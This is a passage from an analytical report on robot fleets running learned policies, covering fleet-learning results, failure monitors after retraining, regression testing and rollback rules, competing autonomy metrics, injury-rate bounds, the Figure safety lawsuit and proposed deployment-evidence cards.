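*Learning from Fleet Experience* tests whether a fleet can keep improving after experts stop correcting it. For each of five tasks, the researchers trained π0 on demonstrations, then on corrections from several robots. After that, people only reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded.

The training method uses failures to decide which successes to study. After a failed attempt, the software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It finds the ten most similar stretches among the stored successes, adds a second on either side, and trains on them more often. Each action chunk has a priority w, which changes after each search:

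w ← 0.88w + share of the chunk inside a retrieved stretch

A chunk's priority approaches 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3, if every search retrieves it, and decays towards zero if no search does. The policy never imitates actions from a failed attempt.

The researchers tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had supplied no training data:

| Task | Robots in training | Success after corrections | Success after learning from the fleet |
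|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charge a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assemble a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Package a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The average rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The new method beat the study's version of RECAP by 11.5 points and a reinforcement-learning method called RLT by 12.3. RLT learned on a single robot and RECAP had only one round of retraining, so these gaps don't measure the learning rules alone.

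Six people who did the same tasks by remote control succeeded about 81% of the time on average, and only 75% of the time on packaging the phone. Operators who fail a quarter of the time will not always supply good corrections, which may be one reason the fleet could improve beyond what their corrections had taught it.

A larger fleet produced a better policy when each robot collected data for the same length of time. On phone packaging, the policy reached 86.7% with 16 robots and 98.3% with 96. The larger fleet also gathered more data in total, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more data from that of more varied robots. The 96-robot run collected 9,834 attempts in a day. It had 30 faults on 22 robots, from flat batteries to full memory, but lost only 1.3% of robot time because the other robots kept working.

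### Monitors fitted to the old policy

A conformal threshold loses its guarantee once the policy changes, as the section on proofs explained. Yu and colleagues therefore ran 30 new attempts after each retraining to reset the alarm threshold, then froze it for the next 30. Wang and colleagues retrain continuously, which leaves little time for this because the policy would keep changing while the new attempts were collected. Their 16 robots completed 1,604 attempts in one eight-hour run. At that pace and a 95% success rate, the fleet would need about 19 minutes to collect 60 successes, or about two and a half hours to collect 60 for each of eight tasks if the attempts were evenly spread.

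Retraining can also change a monitor's inputs. During online training, Wang and colleagues froze the part of the policy that processes images and language and updated only the action expert. A monitor that uses features from the frozen part would still receive familiar inputs, although the policy might now succeed in scenes where it used to fail. A probe on the final layer, like the one in *SAFE*, would receive features it was not trained on. One remedy is to run the monitor on a frozen copy of the old network. *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses such a copy for its searches, so that new failures remain comparable with stored successes. Another remedy is to refit only the monitor's last layer, as Jadhav and colleagues did.

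Monitors based on elapsed time can miss stalls after retraining, because retrained policies are often faster. If a successful order used to take 15 seconds and now takes 12, a progress monitor still set to 15 seconds will classify an arm that has stalled for three seconds as on schedule.

When failures are rarer, a smaller share of alarms is correct, as the section on simulation tests explained. With the 80% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate used there, the improvement on phone packaging would cut the share of correct alarms from 68% to 12%, so most takeovers in a robot-gated system would interrupt attempts that were going well. New failures would also take longer to collect. At the new failure rate of 1.7%, collecting 30 would take about 1,800 attempts, which is 75 minutes for the whole fleet or five days of nonstop work for one robot.

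### Checking for lost skills

Retraining made policies worse on some tasks in several of these experiments. In the 16-robot study, HG-DAgger raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.85, but the score on the tea task fell from 0.64 to 0.60. In the 96-robot study, training with corrections from a single robot could leave the policy worse on the three harder tasks than training on demonstrations alone, perhaps because the policy adapted to one robot and one operator. Learning from only eight robots lowered success on the stool and phone-packaging tasks.

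Retraining a policy on its own successes can make it better or worse, depending on the choice of data and settings. On phone packaging with 16 robots, the full method raised the success rate from 79.2% to 86.7%. Sampling past successes evenly, without using failures to select them, lowered it to 64.2%. Leaving out the extra second on either side of each retrieved stretch lowered it to 57.5%.

A warehouse should test each skill separately, including skills that the new data doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues tested π0.5 on the eight tasks they had trained it on, so their results don't show whether it lost other abilities. Mixing in old data offers some protection against such losses, and they drew about half of each online training batch from the earlier dataset. Amin and colleagues restart each round from the original pretrained model and use all the data collected for the task so far, which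 they found helps keep the policy from drifting over several rounds. The 96-robot method keeps only a rolling window of recent successes, so a policy trained this way all summer might handle winter light less well.

A warehouse would have to run about 550 orders with each version, which would take one arm about four and a half hours per version, to have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate had doubled from 4% to 8%. Testing eight skills at the usual 5% significance level would produce at least one false sign of decline about a third of the time, so an apparent decline calls for a second test before anyone discards the new version.

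### When to roll back

A cautious warehouse would first install the new policy on one arm and decide in advance when to remove it. The betting method from the section on drift tests can provide the rule. The warehouse starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 3 after each failed order and by 0.917 after each success, and restores the old version if the score reaches 20. If the new version fails in at most 4% of orders, the chance of ever removing it by mistake is at most about 5%. If it fails in 12%, the score will reach 20 after roughly 60 orders, or half an hour. A collision or another dangerous movement should trigger immediate removal, whatever the score.

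The other arms should keep running the old version in the meantime. If both versions get worse together, the likely cause is a change in the warehouse, such as a new lamp, and rolling back won't help.

To roll back a policy, the warehouse needs to restore the old weights along with the monitor, thresholds and any filter settings that went with them. Otherwise, it will run the old policy with alarms fitted to the new one. It can usually keep the new data. In the box-assembly test, throughput fell after the first round and doubled after the second, so a warehouse that rolled back and deleted the first round's data might have lost part of the later gain. If a faulty recording caused the problem, such as one with mismatched images and actions, the warehouse also has to remove that data. The fleet systems keep policy versions and dated snapshots of the training data, which the warehouse can use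 to find the affected records.

### Fixed tasks and real drift

None of these experiments followed a robot through months of gradual change. The 96-robot study trained a separate policy for each task on one type of robot. It tested each policy on robots that were new to it, which shows that the gains carried over to machines with slightly different calibration and hardware. Wang and colleagues varied objects, shelves and instructions, but their online training lasted four hours. Yu and colleagues aligned the starting positions within each round to reduce variation.

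Another ARMADA experiment, on folding towels, comes closest to testing drift. Three robots worked in scenes with different distractions for three 20-minute rounds. After each round, the researchers retrained the policy and tested it in a fourth scene that was not in its training data. Success in that scene improved steadily, and the three robots gathered more than twice as much correction data as a single robot did in the same time. This shows that varied data can prepare a policy for a new place, but the experiment didn't measure how quickly a fleet would notice and adapt to changes in its own workplace.

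A proper test of whether retraining compensates for drift would run for months and divide the robot arms into three groups. The first would keep the original policy, the second would retrain on new data, and the third would retrain equally often but only on old data. If the first group's performance declined while the second's held steady, retraining would have compensated for drift. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much of the benefit came from further training alone.

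## Company records and accident reports from working sites

Robots with learned policies already pack orders, fold laundry and tend machines for paying customers. These deployments should be producing the long records that fleet experiments lack, but little of that material is public. Companies choose which figures to publish, and they define "autonomy" differently. To interpret a figure, a reader has to know how much work it covers, who did the counting and what counted as human help.

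### Paid work with remote helpers

*The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) presents results from two companies that use Physical Intelligence's models at customer sites. Each company wrote its own part, so the figures are self-reported.

Ultra's robots pack online orders in American warehouses, so they are the closest match to the packing station. One robot ran the π0.6 model, a predecessor of π0.7, for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. A remote team steps in when the model makes a mistake, and the team's corrections become training data. Ultra doesn't define the 96.4% figure or explain how it chose the shift. If the figure is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, which could mean about nine two-minute interventions or 52 lasting 20 seconds each. If it is a share of items, and the robot packed 150 an hour (the middle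 of the range on Ultra's throughput chart), people helped with about 43 of 1,200 items.

Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Weave defines autonomy as a percentage of total time. Its remote specialists step in until the fold is presentable, so many of their interventions probably concern appearance. Adding Weave's recordings to the model's pretraining halved the interventions per load and cut sequences of two or more consecutive missed grasps by 42%. Weave doesn't give the number of loads behind these percentages, and neither company reports its operating hours, its injuries or how often a safety device stopped a robot.

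Robots from Walden Robotics, which split off from the Toyota Research Institute in January 2026, request help themselves. They have worked full production shifts alongside people since May, tending machines and sorting parts, according to *Data centers to factory floors* (Stevens, 2026). Humanoid.Guide reports that the robots work in a Toyota plant in North America, that customers pay fees to use them, and that Toyota co-led Walden's funding round. The site's owner therefore has a financial interest in the robots' success.

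A robot's help requests don't replace the scanner that protects a coworker. The number of requests also depends on the alarm threshold. The detector from the ten-episode example would interrupt 190 of 1,000 packing orders, for an autonomy rate of 81%. If the warehouse raised the threshold so high that the alarm never sounded, autonomy would rise to 100%, but all 40 failed orders would leave the bench. A help rate is therefore hard to interpret without a count of the failures that triggered no request.

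*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 1X will let owners of its home robot NEO schedule remote expert supervision for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. If owners send the hard chores to the experts, the robot's success rate on the remaining chores will overstate its ability across all chores.

### Three autonomy rates from one shift

Suppose the packing arm handles 1,000 orders that take 30 seconds each, and needs help with 40 of them. Each time, it waits 45 seconds for a remote operator, who then controls the arm for 15 of that order's 30 seconds. The whole run takes 8.8 hours.

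| Definition of autonomy | Rate |
|---|---|
| Share of orders without a takeover | 96.0% |
| Share of time when no person controls the arm | 98.1% |
| Share of time when the arm is neither under human control nor waiting for it | 92.5% |

All three rates are correct, and a company could publish any of them. The last is the most useful to a warehouse manager, because the arm packs nothing while it waits. The first is the easiest to compare with a laboratory success rate.

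Some human help would not appear in any of these autonomy rates. If a worker at the bench picks up a dropped mug and puts it back in the tote, the software records no takeover. An order with the wrong charger counts as autonomous unless somebody notices the mistake. If an operator watches one robot all day and never touches the controls, the robot's autonomy rate is 100%, but the labor cost per robot is higher than if one operator rescued ten robots in turn.

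### Trials in homes and factories

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its newest model, Helix 2.5, its chief executive Adcock (2026) announced in September. In a blind evaluation, the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%) at tidying living rooms, making beds and folding towels, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). The 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 61% if the attempts were independent. It is probably somewhat wider, because there were 14 attempts per home on average and one awkward bedroom could cause several failures.

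Figure scored its own robot, but under strict rules, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, with no credit for partial success. The homes and objects were new to the model, although it had practised the three chores elsewhere. Any safety intervention by a person made the attempt a failure. This is a fair way to measure skill, but the failure total combines attempts where the robot left one toy on the floor with attempts where somebody had to stop it before it fell. For safety, the number of interventions among the 183 failures would be more informative than the total.

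The model succeeded in 56% of attempts with pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behavior and 9% without it. 腾讯科技 explains that the 9% baseline started from random weights, whereas Figure's previous model started from a ready-made vision-language model. Pretraining on the recordings is therefore much better than no pretraining, but this comparison doesn't show how much the recordings would add to a ready-made vision-language model.

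The 56% rate may measure something very different from the 96% rate in the Mercedes-Benz trial of Gemini Robotics 2.5. A robot that put away each of 14 toys correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would clear the room in 56% of attempts. If each success at Mercedes-Benz meant handling a single metal bracket, the robots in the two trials could be about equally reliable per object.

Google ran its trial on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, using Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the job while the VLA model moved the arms, 凤凰网 reports. Google describes the trial as a proof of concept, not a commercial deployment, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026), which lists the rate of human intervention among the figures still to come. The precision of the 96% success rate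 is unknown without the number of attempts. A result of 24 successes out of 25 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 80% to almost 100%, while 960 out of 1,000 would narrow the range to between 95% and 97%.

Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, told either the Chinese financial daily 科创板日报 or its sources that performance dropped only slightly when the robots moved to the real production line.

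 That would be an encouraging sign for the move from laboratory to factory, but the remark came without success rates from before and after.

Google also published two safety results from its own tests. Le Fil Robotique reports that guiding the model with a reasoning step while it worked increased the number of tasks completed by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. A 43% increase could be a rise from 20% to 29% or from 60% to 86%, and the difference would matter to a person standing beside the robot. The second result concerns a gate that judges meaning. On a new set of several hundred disguised harmful requests, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. 凤凰网 points out that Argon, which scored higher, was not the model that moved the arms.

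In an earlier pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, the humanoid Figure 02 moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours over ten months of 2025. Salvador writes that BMW added safety barriers and partitions, so the main protection for workers did not depend on the robot's software. Figure published no success rate for a later demonstration, an August 2026 video of a robot climbing a ladder, according to TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026).

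### Why autonomy says little about injuries

Takeovers are common and injuries are rare, so a short record can measure the takeover rate but miss injuries. Suppose operators take over on 10% of fleet A's orders and 2% of fleet B's, while fleet A injures someone once in 200,000 robot-hours and fleet B once in 2,000. A robot from fleet B would still get through 99.6% of its eight-hour shifts without injuring anyone. A comparison of single shifts would therefore usually favor fleet B, even though it injures people 100 times as often.

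Takeover and injury rates can move in opposite directions. A faster, more confident policy might need fewer takeovers but collide with more force. Operators who rarely have to step in may also pay less attention when they are needed. Takeovers carry a risk too, because a remote operator with a limited view can drive the arm into somebody. A company that counted only injuries under autonomous control would miss injuries caused this way.

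A record without injuries still sets a limit on the injury rate. Suppose injuries occur independently, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of none in n hours is

e^(−λn)

If no injuries occur in n hours, the injury rate is at most about 3/n per hour, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate is λ per hour, the chance of no injuries in n hours is 5% when λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996, or about 3. If the rate were higher than 3/n, that chance would be less than 5%.

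| Record | Hours | Highest injury rate still plausible if nobody was hurt |
|---|---|---|
| One shift | 8 | one per 2.7 hours |
| Figure 02 at BMW | 1,250 | one per 417 hours |
| Agility's robots, to September 2026 | 65,000 | one per 21,700 hours |
| 1,000 robots, 20 hours a day for a year | 7.3 million | one per 2.4 million hours |

The limit for the BMW pilot is about one injury in ten weeks of full-time work. The pilot was probably much safer than that, but 1,250 hours are too few to show it. The calculation also assumes that there were no injuries, and Salvador's account of the pilot doesn't include an injury count. One injury in n hours would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

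The last row shows how many robots the logistics company GXO and Apptronik hope to deploy within four years. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that trials to check safety requirements begin in 2027, and that the rollout depends on meeting agreed targets. A fleet that large could provide evidence that a small pilot can't, if the companies published its operating hours and injuries.

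Hours count towards the limit only if somebody could have been hurt during them. If a worker is within the arm's reach 5% of the time, 1,250 operating hours contain about 62 hours of exposure, and the limit becomes one injury per 21 hours of exposure. When a barrier separates workers from the robot, exposure may be close to zero, so an injury-free record provides almost no evidence about what would happen without it.

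Operating hours from conventional robots can't substitute for the missing hours from VLA robots. Salvador cites an International Federation of Robotics count of five million industrial robots at work in 2025, but that count isn't limited to robots running VLA models. Many industrial robots repeat a fixed program behind a fence, so their accident rate doesn't show how often a VLA model will reach for the wrong thing while working beside a person.

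Near misses can provide evidence sooner than injuries. Suppose the true injury rate is one per 20,000 hours, and that the arm comes within ten centimetres of a worker's hand 100 times as often as it injures someone. In 1,250 hours, a site would expect 0.06 injuries but about six near misses. A site that logged near misses would have a warning, and could see whether the number rose after a software update. The ratio of 100 is invented, and a real site would have to measure its own.

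### The lawsuit against Figure

A lawsuit over Figure's humanoids depends partly on whether such a log existed. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure dismissed several safety concerns because it wanted to reach the market quickly. According to the lawsuit, as described in Ngo's *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (2025), Figure fired him days after a safety complaint. A legal commentary by DDG says the company fired him on 2 September, citing a "change in direction". This account comes from Gruendel's side and is not a court finding.

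The complaint describes two events. In July 2025, a malfunctioning robot allegedly cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door beside an employee, according to the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. A robot also allegedly came within two feet of kicking a person in the head, according to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. Neither account describes an injury. The refrigerator malfunction could have started in a learned policy, a motor controller or a faulty sensor, so it would be premature to count it as a failure of a VLA model.

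Gruendel also alleges that impact tests of the Figure 02 robot produced forces twenty times the pain threshold in ISO/TS 15066, the source of the contact limits for the packing arm. Under the spring model, the robot would have to move at one-twentieth of the speed to stay within the limit. These limits apply where a robot may touch people, so a robot behind a fence can lawfully exceed them because the fence keeps people out of reach. The allegations about missing safeguards therefore matter at least as much as the one about force.

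DDG and *'Skull-Cracking Force'* describe four safeguards that Gruendel says were missing or weakened. Each allegation concerns something that should have left records.

| Safeguard | Allegation | Records that could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Figure abandoned its certification | Test reports and letters to the certifier |
| Barriers | Staff stood near robots without barriers or training | Floor plans, risk assessments and training records |
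| A physical safety feature | Figure removed it because an engineer disliked its look | Approvals of design changes |
| Incident and near-miss log | Figure had no formal system | The log itself, if it exists |

A court could decide whether Figure fired Gruendel unlawfully without deciding whether the robots were dangerous, so even a final judgment might not settle the disputes in the table.

Lists of AI incidents need the same care. The OECD's incident monitor covers the case in *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), an entry with an AI-written summary and a notice that its contents are not the organisation's official views. The entry shows that somebody made an allegation, so counting such entries as accidents would mix claims with confirmed harm. A short list wouldn't prove safety either, because companies may not report every incident.

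### Deployment-evidence cards

*Deployment intelligence for physical AI* (Ando, 2026) proposes that companies publish deployment-evidence cards for robots at work. Ando separates capability evidence, which shows that a robot can do a task, from deployment evidence, which shows whether it stays valid, safe and accountable when its site, its model or the assumptions behind it change. Figure's 420 attempts are capability evidence, while a two-year record of takeovers, faults and injuries at one warehouse, with the date of every update, would be deployment evidence.

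Ando wants to assess the whole working system, made up of the policy, the robot's body, the site, the people's workflow, the safety equipment and the system's governance. The proposal keeps task success as a measure and adds a set of readiness measures, which Ando calls a readiness vector. It also extends the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, so that the description can change as the site does. If a warehouse started to stock glossy bags, for example, somebody would have to check whether the old evidence still applied.

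Ando offers the cards as a reporting norm. They would oblige a company to publish something only if a customer, an insurer or a regulator insisted on them. The legal duties to record and report incidents, described in the section on standards, mostly send information to the authorities and not to the public. For the packing station, a card that covered all six parts of the system might look like this:

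| Part of the system | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version, installation date and hours since the last update |
| Body | Stopping time at the last test, and wear of the gripper pads |
| Site | Range of products, lighting, and hours with a person within reach |
| Workflow | Takeovers per 1,000 orders, who started them, and how long people waited and steered |
| Safety equipment | Protective stops, faults and dates of inspection |
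| Governance | Who approves updates, and all injuries and near misses |

With these entries, a reader could calculate any of the three autonomy rates and apply the rule of three to the right number of hours. Ultra and Weave compare takeovers or success rates across model versions, so they must already record much of the workflow row.

The weakness is that companies would still count their own results, and counting honestly can make a company look worse. A warehouse that logs 40 near misses a year will seem more dangerous than a competitor that reports none, even if the competitor doesn't keep a log. It would help to check the counts against the safety scanner, which records each time it stops the arm for a person. A customer who sees a card with 300 protective stops and no near misses should ask how the company defines a near miss.
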